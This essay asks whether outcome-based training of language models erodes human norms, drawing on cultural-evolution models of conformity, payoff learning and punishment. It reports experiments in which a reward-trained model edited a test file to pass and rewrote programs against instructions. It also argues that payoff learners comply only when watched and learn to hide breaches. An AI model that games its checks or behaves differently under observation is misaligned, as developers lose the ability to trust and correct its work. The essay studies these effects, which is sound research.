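# Does moving from imitation to outcome-driven training pull AI behaviour away from human norms?

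## What copying, payoff learning and norms are

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. It first learns by imitating a vast body of human writing. Its developers then train it more and more on outcomes, such as whether the code it writes passes a set of tests. People can similarly learn by copying others or by repeating what has brought them good results, which is called payoff learning. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how habits and beliefs spread from person to person, have long had models that predict which social norms last when payoff learning takes over from copying. The question here is whether those predictions also hold for AI.

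Bug fixing shows the change on a small scale. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to repair faulty Python programs that people had submitted to programming contests. One program sorted a list but discarded the result, and used a caret for powers where Python needs two asterisks. Changing a few characters would fix both errors. A model trained on 22,000 human repairs corrected the carets but missed the sorting error and left the logic unchanged, so its patch looked human but did not work. Another model, trained on whether its repairs passed the tests, replaced the whole program despite instructions not to. That rewrite also failed, but across the whole test set this model repaired more programs than the one trained on human repairs.

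The same researchers also gave the model an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine a few integers to reach a target. The model received a blank solution file and a finished test file, and had to return both without changing the test. The reward depended on whether the returned solution passed the returned test. After outcome training, the model edited the test instead of solving the puzzle.

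A programmer might object to both the rewrite and the rigged test, but these are different kinds of objection, and explaining the difference requires some definitions.

### Norms, human-likeness and cooperation

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they tend to disapprove of or punish those who break it. Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, define it in nearly the same way, as a standard of behaviour that people learn and that their community shares and enforces. Enforcement separates a norm from a habit. Social scientists also use the word more loosely. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, explain that descriptive norms are beliefs about what others do, while injunctive norms are beliefs about what others think one should do.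 Only injunctive norms fit the definition given here, because descriptive norms concern how common a behaviour is.

Editing the test is a breach under this definition because it breaks an explicit instruction and people who set tests disapprove of cheating on them. It is less clear whether the rewrite is a breach. Human patches are usually small, and Damani and colleagues measured how far the model's patches departed from that pattern by counting the tokens (words or fragments of words) the model inserted or deleted. They did not measure whether programmers disapprove of large patches, so their bug-fixing results show only a loss of human-likeness. Human-likeness is how closely a model's behaviour matches the statistical distribution of human behaviour, including human errors and rule-breaking.

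Speeding shows how much human-like behaviour can differ from following human norms. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports a survey of about 2,700 licensed American drivers. In it, 48% admitted to driving 15 miles per hour over the limit on a freeway in the previous 30 days, yet 83% believed that people important to them would disapprove of it. *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, an official publication, reports that 44% of car drivers were over the motorway limit in 2024 when traffic flowed freely. So a population of driving programs that behaved exactly like people would include many speeders. A program that never sped would follow the norm better than people do, and an observer could tell it apart from human drivers for that reason.

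However, a driver slightly over the speed limit may break the law without breaking a norm. Many participants in the research behind the AAA Foundation's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026) regarded about 10 miles per hour over the limit as acceptable, and 49% of drivers in its national survey agreed that going with the flow of traffic was safer than obeying the limit. The British figure counts any speed over the limit, so the American figure is better evidence of norm-breaking.

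Cooperation is also different from following norms. Cooperating means giving something up to benefit one's group, which many norms don't require. Chudek and Henrich point to rituals, food taboos and rules of dress, which communities enforce through reputation just as they enforce cooperation. And people can break a norm by cooperating, as students do when they share answers during an exam.

Cooperation is hard to explain in a social dilemma, where each person gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot and the experimenter multiplies the contributions and shares the result equally. Suppose four players hold 10 units each and the experimenter doubles the pot.

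- If all four contribute everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player ends with 20.
- If one player keeps his 10 units, the pot of 30 becomes 60. Each player receives 15, and the one who contributed nothing ends with 25.
- If nobody contributes, each player ends with 10.

A player gets back half of every unit he contributes, whatever the others do. He therefore always earns more by keeping his money, but the group earns less when he does.

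Chudek and Henrich contrast this structure with coordination, where people benefit from doing the same as their partners, as when everyone walks on the same side of a path. Anyone who breaks a coordination norm is immediately worse off, so a learner who cares only about payoffs has a reason to follow it. The same learner has no such reason to keep contributing to the pot unless the others do something about defectors.

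### Four ways of learning

If a newcomer watches the round in which three players contributed and one did not, his next move depends on how he learns.

Under unbiased copying, he adopts a behaviour with a probability equal to its frequency in the group, so he contributes with a probability of 75%. Under conformist copying, he adopts the majority behaviour with a probability higher than its frequency, perhaps 90%. He doesn't need to know what anyone earned in either case.

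Payoff-biased copying means copying people one sees doing well. The newcomer sees that the defector ended up with 25 units and the contributors with 15, so he copies the defector. Individual payoff learning means repeating what has paid off for oneself, without copying anyone. Here the newcomer contributes in some rounds and not in others, and learns from his own results that contributing costs him money.

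Real people mix these rules, and they respond to more than material payoffs. Gavrilets and colleagues list a desire for approval and a wish to avoid punishment among the reasons people follow norms. They also list internalisation, in which a person adopts a norm as their own value and feels discomfort at breaking it, even when breaking it would benefit them. Someone who has internalised contributing may keep doing it long after realising that they would gain more by stopping.

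### How a language model learns

Training begins with next-token prediction. The model takes in human text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. A model with only this training is called a base model. It hasn't been trained to keep some human habits and drop others, so it can continue a bigoted rant as readily as a recipe.

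Everything after that is post-training. Developers often start by fine-tuning on demonstrations, which is the same prediction exercise on a smaller set of examples chosen to show the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning may follow. The model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes the two main varieties. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. An RLVR model usually writes a chain of reasoning before it answers, and in the form the paper describes, the check applies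 only to the final answer.

Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards the result of an attempt rather than its resemblance to a demonstration, and RLVR is the plainest case. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to follow training on demonstrations. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it both after a round of demonstrations and directly on base models, a shortcut the Chinese company DeepSeek had used before them.

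Each stage has a rough counterpart in human learning.

| Stage of training | What the feedback depends on | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Whether the model expected the words that a person wrote | Unbiased copying |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | The same, for examples that developers selected | Copying from chosen teachers |
| RLHF | Whether people would be likely to prefer the answer | Learning from approval |
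| RLVR | Whether the result passes an automatic check | Individual payoff learning |

Prediction resembles unbiased copying because the best predictor gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency. Fine-tuning can come closer to payoff-biased copying, depending on who picks the examples. For a story-writing task, Damani and colleagues kept only human stories that Reddit readers had scored highly, so the model copied successful stories without being given the scores.

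Their arithmetic puzzle fits the table rather well. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and one in ten contained cheating. The model trained only to imitate them showed little cheating. Payoff learning, in the form of RLVR, then started from that model and raised the cheating rate above 96% in every version of the combination they compared. The experiment shows how fast a reward can spread a bad habit, but it is weaker evidence that a reward would have created one from nothing, because the demonstrations already included the trick.

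Learning from approval is hard to classify as either copying or payoff learning. In the story task, the reward came from another language model, which judged whether each new story was better than a human one. That reward gave the storytelling model no incentive to stay typical. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. An AI judge is only a stand-in for human readers, but the result suggests that approval doesn't guarantee resemblance.

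### Where the comparison is loose

Cultural evolution is about populations, but a training run has one learner. In a community, other people may shun or fine someone who breaks a norm, or follow their example. The nearest thing to a population in RLVR is a batch of attempts. Damani and colleagues had the model try each problem eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored better than the rest. These attempts don't interact, so none can exploit or punish another, and the problem is not a public goods game. A rigged test instead harms the developer, who wanted the problem solved.

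The developer also sets the payoffs by deciding exactly what earns reward, whereas a farmer cannot decide what his harvest will be worth to him. In the puzzle, Damani and colleagues deliberately scored each solution against the model's own copy of the test file. Scoring it against the original would have removed the gain from editing the copy, and they trained a comparison model that way. When a norm fails under outcome training, the failure is therefore evidence about the reward as well as the learning rule. A developer can leave a loophole open, but can also penalise the model for using it.

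RLVR never shows the model the rewards other learners receive, so it has no real counterpart to payoff-biased copying. Predictions about people who copy more successful neighbours therefore may not hold for RLVR. Predictions about individual payoff learning carry over more safely.

### A claim that evidence could refute

Given these limits, the claim to test is that after outcome training, a model follows human norms less often wherever breaking them raises its reward and nothing in the reward penalises the breach. The claim would be wrong if models kept following such norms under sustained pressure. It does not predict that norms will weaken if following them loses the model no reward, and it predicts that norms which earn reward will grow stronger.

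A stronger version of the claim, which does not follow from the narrow one, is that the loss spreads to situations where no reward was ever at stake. RLVR mostly rewards mathematics and code, and what a model learns from them may not carry over to other tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that reasoning models with mathematical training did worse than ordinary chat models on a benchmark of everyday requests. If skills don't transfer, that is some reason to doubt that bad habits will, but a weak one, because a habit of looking for loopholes could be useful in far more situations than algebra is.

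Three kinds of evidence bear on this question. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, is the most direct evidence on norm-following, at least when it breaks a rule that people would enforce. Social dilemmas played by language models test cooperation, and statistical comparisons between models' and people's answers test human-likeness. For each kind, the best comparison is between the same model before and after outcome training, because two different products differ in many other ways. One kind of evidence can't replace another. For example, a driving program that stopped speeding would score better on norms and worse on human-likeness, without playing a public goods game any differently.

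## How norms fare in theory when learners switch from copying to payoffs

The prediction that payoff learning weakens some norms and spares others comes from a few short equations. Each gives the change, after one round of learning, in the share of a group that follows a norm. Boyd and Richerson (1985) provided the basis for modelling copying this way in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. Here, A means following the norm, B means breaking it, and p is the share of people who do A. If 70% of a village turns up to clear the irrigation ditches, p is 0.7, and the share who stay at home, 1 − p, is 0.3.

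### An equation for each way of learning

Under unbiased copying, the share of people who follow the norm, p, stays the same on average, because newcomers adopt the norm at the rate others already follow it. In a small group, p can still drift by chance. If random copying continues for long enough, everyone ends up doing the same thing, and the probability that they all follow the norm equals the share who followed it at the start.

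Under conformist copying, the change in p is

Δp = D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D is the strength of conformity, from 0 for an unbiased copier to 1 for someone who always sides with the majority he sees. *Model 5*, a page of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, derives the equation from Boyd and Richerson's assumptions. Each newcomer observes three people, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. If all three follow the norm, he follows it, and if none does, he doesn't. If two of the three follow it, an unbiased copier would do so with a probability of 2/3, and a conformist adds D/3 to that. If only one follows it, the conformist subtracts D/3 from 1/3. Multiplying each probability by the chance of meeting that mix of people, and adding up the results, gives the equation.

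The factor 2p − 1 is followers' lead over non-followers. It is positive when more than half of the group follows the norm and negative when less than half does, so conformity always enlarges the majority. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when everyone behaves alike, because a learner who sees only one behaviour has nothing to choose between. With D at its maximum, a 70% share of followers rises to 78.4% in one round, and a 30% share falls to 21.6%. Given enough rounds, conformity alone moves the share to 100% or zero.

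Other formulas for conformity work in a similar way. In *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), diners choose among five restaurants, and the model makes them conformists by raising the number of guests at each one to a power. If there were only two restaurants and the power were 2, the one with 70% of the guests would attract about 84% of newcomers. A language model's temperature setting applies the same arithmetic to the probabilities of its next token. At a low temperature, a model that has learned human frequencies therefore produces common continuations more often than people do, although the setting doesn't change what the model has learned.

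Payoff-biased copying replaces the majority's lead with a difference in payoffs:

Δp = b p(1 − p)(payoff of A − payoff of B)

Here each learner compares payoffs with one random person and tends to adopt that person's behaviour if it earned more. Change is possible only when the two behave differently, so p(1 − p) appears again. The constant b measures how strongly people respond to a given difference in payoffs. The direction of change depends on the payoffs, and popularity affects only the speed. In the public goods game described earlier, a defector always earns 10 units more than a contributor, so contributing declines whether 5% or 95% of people do it.

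The response to payoffs can be fast. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, applied an equation of this type to hybrid corn, which became available to Iowa farmers in 1928 and yielded about 20% more than existing varieties. Nearly all of the farmers had adopted it by 1941. The equation predicts a much slower spread for a 20% advantage, and full adoption in 13 years only if the advantage is about 50%. McElreath and Henrich conclude that the farmers' way of learning magnified the difference in payoffs. The real spread also started more slowly than the equation predicts and then sped up, so the farmers were probably doing more than comparing yields.

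Individual payoff learning can follow the same equation, with p now standing for the probability that one person follows the norm. Suppose that after each attempt, the person becomes more likely to repeat what they just did, in proportion to its payoff. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, an attempt at A, which happens with probability p, raises p by b(1 − p) times its payoff. An attempt at B, which happens with probability 1 − p, lowers p by bp times its payoff. The average change is again b p(1 − p) times A's payoff minus B's.

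This matters because individual payoff learning is the nearest human counterpart to RLVR. The algorithms that train language models are more complicated than this rule, but they too can reinforce only what the model tries. The cheating in the demonstrations for Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle mattered partly because it put p for cheating well above zero before the model received any reward.

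### A threshold for costly cooperation

People rarely rely on one learning rule, so it matters how much copying it takes to sustain a norm when payoffs work against it. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) model this in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*. In their model, a share g of all learning is conformist, meaning that people follow the majority, and the remaining 1 − g is payoff-based, meaning that they copy successful people. Moving from imitation to payoffs means lowering g.

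The model puts the two kinds of learning on the same scale by representing conformity as an imaginary game. In this game, a person who meets someone behaving the same way gets a payoff of s, the strength of conformity, and otherwise gets zero. The model then combines the real and imaginary payoffs in a single table, weighting each kind by its share of learning.

| | Partner follows the norm | Partner breaks the norm |
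|---|---|---|
| **Follows the norm** | (1 − g) × real payoff + g × s | (1 − g) × real payoff |
| **Breaks the norm** | (1 − g) × real payoff | (1 − g) × real payoff + g × s |

When a share p of the group follows the norm, following it is better than breaking it by

(1 − g)(payoff of A − payoff of B) + g s(2p − 1)

The norm gains followers when this sum is positive and loses them when it is negative. The second term contains the majority's lead, as in the conformist equation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) earlier added the two forces in much the same way in *Why People Punish Defectors*.

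For example, a norm of cooperation might cost each follower 1, whatever the others do, in a group where conformity has a strength of 2. If everyone cooperates, the majority's lead is 1, so conformity supports the norm with a force of g × 2, while payoff learning pushes against it with a force of (1 − g) × 1. Conformity is stronger when g is above 1/3. More generally, universal cooperation is stable only if g exceeds c/(c + s), where c is the cost of cooperating and s is the strength of conformity.

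Even when g is above the threshold, the norm declines if too few people cooperate to begin with. At g = 0.5, the tipping point is 75% cooperation, where conformity and payoffs balance. If 90% cooperate, conformity supports the norm with a force of 0.8 against 0.5 from payoffs, and cooperation spreads to the rest of the group. If 70% cooperate, conformity supplies only 0.4 and the norm declines, even though most people still follow it. At g = 0.2 there is no tipping point, because payoffs push against the norm with a force of 0.8 and conformity could supply at most 0.4, even if everyone cooperated.

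The table below shows these three cases over time. In each round, the change in p is the sum above times p(1 − p) times a learning rate of 0.5.

| Rounds of learning | g = 0.5, starting at 90% | g = 0.5, starting at 70% | g = 0.2, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 96% | 62% | 73% |
| 10 | 99% | 35% | 30% |
| 15 | Over 99% | 1% | 1% |

In the last column, cooperation falls by 17 points in the first five rounds and by 43 in the next five. Conformity slows the decline while most people still cooperate, then speeds it up once cooperators are in the minority. Anyone who measured this norm early would probably underestimate how far cooperation would later fall.

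The threshold of 1/3 depends on the arbitrary assumption that conformity is twice as strong as the cost of cooperating. Henrich and Boyd scale payoffs so that this cost equals the strongest possible pull of conformity, which puts the threshold at 1/2. In the social dilemma that Molleman and colleagues plot, conformity is weaker than the cost, and their formula gives a threshold of 2/3. Henrich and Boyd doubt that people are ever conformist enough to pass 1/2, because such a group would never adopt a useful new practice. They conclude that conformity alone is unlikely to sustain costly cooperation, and turn to punishment, which can remove the advantage of defecting.

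The threshold is also hard to apply to language models because it depends on conformist copying, whereas next-token prediction is closer to unbiased copying, which favours neither the majority nor the minority. If half of the learning in the example were unbiased instead of conformist, only the payoff term would be left, and the norm would decline at half speed from any starting point until nobody followed it. Unbiased copying can delay the loss of a norm that lowers its followers' payoffs, but it creates no tipping point above which the norm is safe. This result applies when learners copy a group whose behaviour is itself changing. It would not apply to a model that kept training on a fixed body of human text, because the frequencies in the text would stay the same however the model behaved.

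### Norms that pay for themselves

Molleman and colleagues' model covers three cases, including cooperation in a social dilemma and the coordination game, in which each behaviour's payoff rises as more people adopt it. Molleman (2014), in *Social learning and human cooperation*, gives the example of driving on the left or the right side of the road. Once nearly everyone drives on the right, payoffs and conformity both favour keeping to the right, so lowering g from 1 to 0 doesn't endanger the norm.

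Switching from copying to payoffs does change the tipping point between two rival conventions. In the example that Molleman and colleagues plot, people earn 0.2 each if all use one convention and 1 each if all use the other. Under conformity alone, the group settles on whichever convention more than half of it uses. Under payoff learning alone, the worse convention needs more than two-thirds of the group to survive. So if 60% use the worse convention, the group would settle on it under conformity but abandon it under payoff learning. If 90% use it, the group is stuck with it either way, because anyone who switches alone does worse.

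In the evasion game, each behaviour earns a higher payoff when it is rare. One example is choosing the less crowded of two places to forage. The standard example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals or people want the same resource. A dove shares it or gives way, and a hawk fights for it. A hawk does well among doves, but two hawks injure each other. With the payoffs Molleman and colleagues use, payoff learning settles at one-third doves and two-thirds hawks, with average earnings of 0.33. Members of an all-dove group would earn 0.6 each, and members of an all-hawk group would earn nothing.

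Strong conformity destroys this mixture and moves the whole group to whichever behaviour the majority already follows. A group with a majority of doves would become all doves, while one that started with one-third doves would become all hawks. If an all-dove group then switched to payoff learning, the norm against fighting would lose two-thirds of its followers but wouldn't disappear.

Molleman and colleagues checked these results with a second model that has no imaginary game. In a group of 30, they repeatedly drew two people at random and let one learn from the other, either by comparing payoffs or by seeing which behaviour was more common. When all learning was payoff-based, the probability that cooperation took over in the social dilemma was always lower than the starting share of cooperators, which is the probability under random copying. Adding conformity raised that probability when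 most people already cooperated.

The second model also showed that a small group can lose a low-payoff coordination convention when learners move from copying to payoffs, even though the convention is stable on average. When everyone uses the worse of two conventions, a person who switches loses only a little, so under payoff learning a few people will switch by chance. A run of such switches can push a small group past the tipping point, though conformity makes this less likely.

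### Costly norms and coordinating norms

These results suggest that the effect of switching from copying to payoffs depends on the kind of norm. The models predict that the switch endangers norms that a person would do better to break while others keep following them, such as contributing to a common pot. They predict that it spares norms that a person does better to follow as long as enough others do, such as driving on the agreed side of the road. Where breaking a norm benefits a person only while few others break it, as in the hawk-dove game, they predict partial compliance.

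Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, reserve the term "social norm" for regularities that arise in social dilemmas, which would exclude the rule about which side of the road to drive on. The definition used here also covers that rule, because people expect one another to keep to the correct side and disapprove of those who don't.

Driving illustrates the difference. Speeding gets a driver home sooner, while driving on the wrong side of the road is likely to hit somebody. As noted earlier, many American drivers admit to speeding, and clearly far fewer drive on the wrong side. This contrast fits the theory but hardly tests it, because the two offences also differ in how dangerous they are and how the police treat them.

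A norm that helps one learner coordinate with others can lower another learner's payoff. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a teaching text, uses language as its main example of coordination, because words work only if speakers use them in the same way. A person who invents his own words loses out at once because nobody understands him. A language model likewise loses reward if the automatic check can't read its final answer, so outcome training should teach it to use the required format. But if the check ignores the reasoning before the answer, the model loses nothing by reasoning in a way that people can't follow.

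Predicting whether a particular model will follow a norm therefore requires knowing how breaking that norm would change its reward. For example, a model that leaves a test file alone gives up reward only if a rigged test would earn full marks.

### How conformity can keep cooperation out

So far, conformity has seemed to help cooperation, since it can protect a cooperative norm that most people already follow. Molleman and colleagues reach a less favourable view of conformity when they ask how such a norm could arise and spread. Their model divides 1,000 people into between 10 and 200 groups and starts with a single cooperator. Within groups, people learn from payoffs or from the majority. On rare occasions, someone compares payoffs with a member of another group. Those comparisons favour cooperation, because people in a cooperative group earn more than people in a group of defectors.

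Molleman and colleagues found that cooperation took over the whole population more easily when conformist learning replaced some of the payoff learning. The reduction in payoff learning caused this, and conformity itself was a hindrance. When random copying replaced payoff learning instead, cooperation spread more easily than it did with conformity, across the whole range of settings they tried. A lone cooperator in a group of defectors earns less than they do and is also in the minority, so both payoff learning and conformity push him towards defecting.

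This conclusion can change if groups compete in other ways. Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing (2013), in *Cultural evolution of cooperation*, found that conformity can promote cooperation when whole groups replace other groups. If cooperators have to spread one at a time from group to group, cooperation fails to evolve. McElreath and Henrich suggest that conformity might help because immigrants who adopt local beliefs don't dilute them, so groups stay different from one another and a cooperative group can keep its advantage. The disagreement is largely about how groups competed in human history, which these models can't settle.

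Payoff-biased copying also looks better when people can see beyond their own group. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) showed that imitation can quickly spread norms that benefit the group when a population has the right structure. In Molleman and colleagues' model, copying success works against cooperation when people copy their neighbours but favours it when they copy across groups. People who learn only from their own results miss this benefit because they never find out that a more cooperative group is richer. RLVR has the same limitation, because a model that improves its own score receives no signal that everyone would be better off if all models behaved differently.

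### Copying keeps bad norms too

The condition for a norm to survive depends on the cost to the follower, the strength of conformity and the share of conformist learning, but not on the benefit to the group. In the worked example, a rule that cost each follower 1 and benefited nobody would last as well as cooperation. *Model 19*, from the same tutorial as the conformist equation, describes conformity as blind to payoffs, since it depends on how common a behaviour is and not on whether it is correct.

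According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, shows that a norm can be stable even if it lowers the payoffs of both the individual and the group. He also objects to theories in which people absorb norms regardless of the effect on their own payoffs, because people often reject and change social rules.

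Payoff learning would remove a rule that leaves its followers worse off and helps nobody, for the same reason that it would remove contributions to the common pot. It also lets in improvements that conformity would block, as it did with hybrid corn. Some theorists therefore expect people to use both conformity and payoff learning. In *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, Hong modelled learners who weigh popularity and payoffs in a single decision, and found that an intermediate level of conformity may serve them best. It keeps out behaviours with low payoffs but still lets better ones take over.

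Copying can also be the wiser choice when payoffs are hard to judge. *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments* (Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich, 2012) found that evolution strongly favours conformist copying when different places call for different behaviour, especially if people migrate often and learning alone takes a lot of effort. A newcomer who does what most locals do will usually pick up behaviour that works there without having to discover why it works. If he drops a local custom because it seems to leave him worse off, he may be right, but he may also have missed its purpose.

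Learners who follow payoffs cannot tell these cases apart either. They drop a cruel custom as readily as a fair one if each lowers their payoff by the same amount, and they keep a cruel custom that raises it. A language model that learns human norms from text learns both kinds. If outcome training makes it follow some of them less, whether that is a loss depends on which norms they were and whom they protected.

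## How punishment can make payoff learning protect norms

A norm that lowers a player's payoff can survive payoff learning if breaking it lowers the payoff even more. In the public goods game described earlier, a player whose three partners contributed ended with 25 units instead of 20 if he kept his money. Suppose the experimenter inspects some of the players after each round and imposes a 20-unit fine on any of them who kept his money.

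### When compliance pays

A payoff learner does better by following a norm when

q × F > c

where q is the chance that somebody detects a breach, F is the penalty and c is the gain from the breach. The table applies this to a player whose three partners all contribute.

| Chance of inspection | Average result of contributing | Average result of keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 25 |
| 10% | 20 | 23 |
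| 25% | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 17 |

Compliance pays once the chance of inspection is above 25%, or above 12.5% if the fine were 40 units. In terms of expected payoff, a rare inspection with a huge fine works as well as a frequent one with a modest fine. But someone who learns only from his own results may play many rounds before he is fined, and in the meantime he learns that keeping the money pays.

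Someone who copies successful players needs a stronger deterrent. He sees the defector finish 10 units ahead of the contributors, so a fine of 20 would deter him only if the experimenter inspected more than half of the time. Wrongful fines weaken the deterrent. If the experimenter mistakenly fines contributors with probability w, the condition becomes (q − w) × F > c, because only the added risk of a fine from defecting gives anyone a reason to comply.

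The inequality implies that compliance rises and falls with monitoring. If inspections fall from 40% to 10%, contributing goes from being 3 units better than keeping the money to being 3 units worse. But behaviour changes gradually. Under the equation for individual payoff learning, with a learning rate of 0.05, a player who had been contributing 90% of the time would contribute 82% of the time after five rounds, 68% after ten and 51% after fifteen. Someone observing him after five rounds might wrongly conclude that he was acting on principle.

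A player who can tell when the experimenter is watching can learn to contribute in those rounds and keep his money in the others, instead of averaging over all rounds. He may also learn to hide his breaches. If spending 1 unit on concealment cuts his chance of detection from 40% to 5%, a hidden breach gains him 5 units and costs him 1 for concealment and 1 in expected fines. He ends up 3 units better off than if he had complied, and only a fine above 80 units would deter him. A payoff learner who faces a penalty therefore learns to avoid detected breaches, which he can do without following the norm.

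### Who pays for the punishment

So far, an experimenter has done the punishing. In a village without police, the villagers have to do it themselves, and it costs them time, effort and goodwill. Henrich and Boyd modelled this situation. Members of a group first decide whether to contribute, and those who are willing to punish then each impose a loss on every defector. Contributing pays when

N × k × (1 − e) × F > c

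where N is the size of the group, k is the share of members who punish, F is the loss each of them inflicts, and e is the small chance that someone who means to punish fails to do so. For example, in a group of 20 where contributing costs 5, each punisher takes 1 from a defector and people slip up 2% of the time, contributing pays if just over a quarter of the group punishes.

Punishment is hard to sustain because it is itself a contribution to the public good. A villager who clears the ditches but never confronts a shirker enjoys the same ditches and avoids the quarrels. Payoff learners will notice this and stop punishing, after which shirking again brings the higher payoff. Henrich and Boyd call people who contribute but don't punish second-order free riders. Punishing them as well recreates the problem, because that punishment also burdens whoever carries it out.

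Their solution is a small amount of conformity. When nearly everyone contributes, punishers have little to do, since the only defections are mistakes. In the example, a group of 20 produces 0.4 mistaken defections per round. If punishing a defector costs 0.5, a punisher loses about 0.2 per round, compared with the 5 he pays to contribute. Conformity that is far too weak to sustain contributions directly can therefore sustain punishment, and punishment then makes contributing pay. Their formulas give these thresholds for the example:

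| What conformity has to sustain | Share of learning that must be conformist |
|---|---|
| Contributing, with no punishment | 50% |
| Punishing defectors | 1% |
| Punishing people who don't punish defectors | 0.4% |

The threshold keeps falling at higher levels because each level deals with a rarer combination of mistakes. This happens only if the group makes fewer than one mistake per round on average. In a group of 100 with the same error rate, the threshold would not keep falling.

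Punishment can also help when it only partly offsets the gain from defecting. If the expected penalty covers 80% of that gain, conformity has to make up about 17% of learning to offset the rest. Henrich and Boyd suggest this may explain why Americans pay more tax than the risk of a penalty would justify. People who feel they ought to pay tax would behave the same way, so the example doesn't show that conformity is responsible.

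Without conformity, cooperation is never stable in this model, so a population of pure payoff learners would lose its punishers and then its norm. This result doesn't apply when an outside party does the punishing and isn't learning to avoid the loss in payoff that punishing brings, as when a developer penalises a language model for rigging a test. Henrich and Boyd find outside enforcers unsatisfying because they want to explain how punishment arose before there were states, but developers don't need to explain that.

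### Punishment can preserve almost anything

The compliance inequality doesn't measure whether a norm does any good. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) concludes that a rule can therefore last whether it helps the group or harms it, provided people punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish, and the punishment is severe enough. The paper's examples include wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.

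Payoff learning therefore doesn't reliably remove useless or harmful rules. Once a group punishes breaches of such a rule, the same learning keeps the rule in place, because breaking it now brings a lower payoff than following it.

Punishment may also explain why neighbouring groups keep different customs. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, compared the forces that could sustain such differences when everyone shares a bias towards a particular behaviour. Their learners choose a value on a scale, such as how much to contribute, by combining that bias with what they see others do. With conformity alone, every group ends up at the value the bias favours. Payoff-biased copying moves a group towards what works best locally. If the bias favours 0, the local environment favours 10 and the evidence from payoffs weighs three times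 as much as the bias, the group settles at 7.5 whatever its ancestors did. Payoffs therefore preserve a difference between groups only if their environments differ.

Norm reinforcement includes rewarding people who follow a norm as well as punishing those who break it. Among the Ache of Paraguay, for example, teenage boys who join a hunt receive an adult's share of the meat, while those who stay behind may get nothing. Reinforcement can also lead payoff learning to preserve differences between groups. In Manning and colleagues' second model, people do well if their behaviour is typical of their own group and unlike that of other groups. Payoff learning then keeps the groups different, and each group's final behaviour depends on how it started. The differences collapse only if the shared bias is too strong.

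That model deals with markers of group membership, such as dress or accent, which give people a reason to differ from their neighbours. Manning and colleagues expect reinforced behaviour to drift towards the shared bias if it is neither a group marker nor locally useful, so their result is narrower than "anything else". It also casts some doubt on the 1% threshold in Henrich and Boyd's model. If shared biases override weak conformity, even a slight common reluctance to punish might be enough to do so.

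### Learning to punish and to comply

In these models, any agent can punish simply by choosing to. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents must learn how to punish. The agents are small neural networks that begin with random behaviour and learn from reward alone. They see a two-dimensional world as coloured pixels, and nothing in their design represents a rule or a punishment.

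Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, forage for berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every further berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many others, so it is hard to learn which one was poisonous. Agents can also fire a beam. The agent that fires it loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35.

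The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry made the eater appear a different colour to the other agents, and any agent that hit the eater with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third set added a pointless taboo on one harmless berry, with the same consequences.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo against it. Their total reward was also higher with the taboo, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The taboo helps because the punishment beam usually hits before the poison takes effect, which makes the mistake easier to trace.

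The order in which behaviour changed fits the compliance inequality. An agent gains at most 4 points from eating a harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if it is hit as punishment, so it scores better by avoiding the berry once the chance of a hit is above about 11%. At first the agents were poor at punishing. They then punished successfully more often, and only after that began to eat fewer taboo berries.

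The pointless rule sped this up by giving agents more offenders to practise catching. That skill carries over from one taboo to another, whereas compliance has to be learned separately for each berry. Agents with both taboos spent less time poisoned than agents with only the useful one. They eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total, although their world contained twice as many.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 separate populations under each of the two sets of rules with taboos, and compared total reward over ten successive periods of training. The populations with the pointless rule earned significantly more reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The reported test statistics imply leads of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are large, though the smallest is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The advantage was temporary because the group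 keeps losing reward by enforcing a rule that protects nobody.

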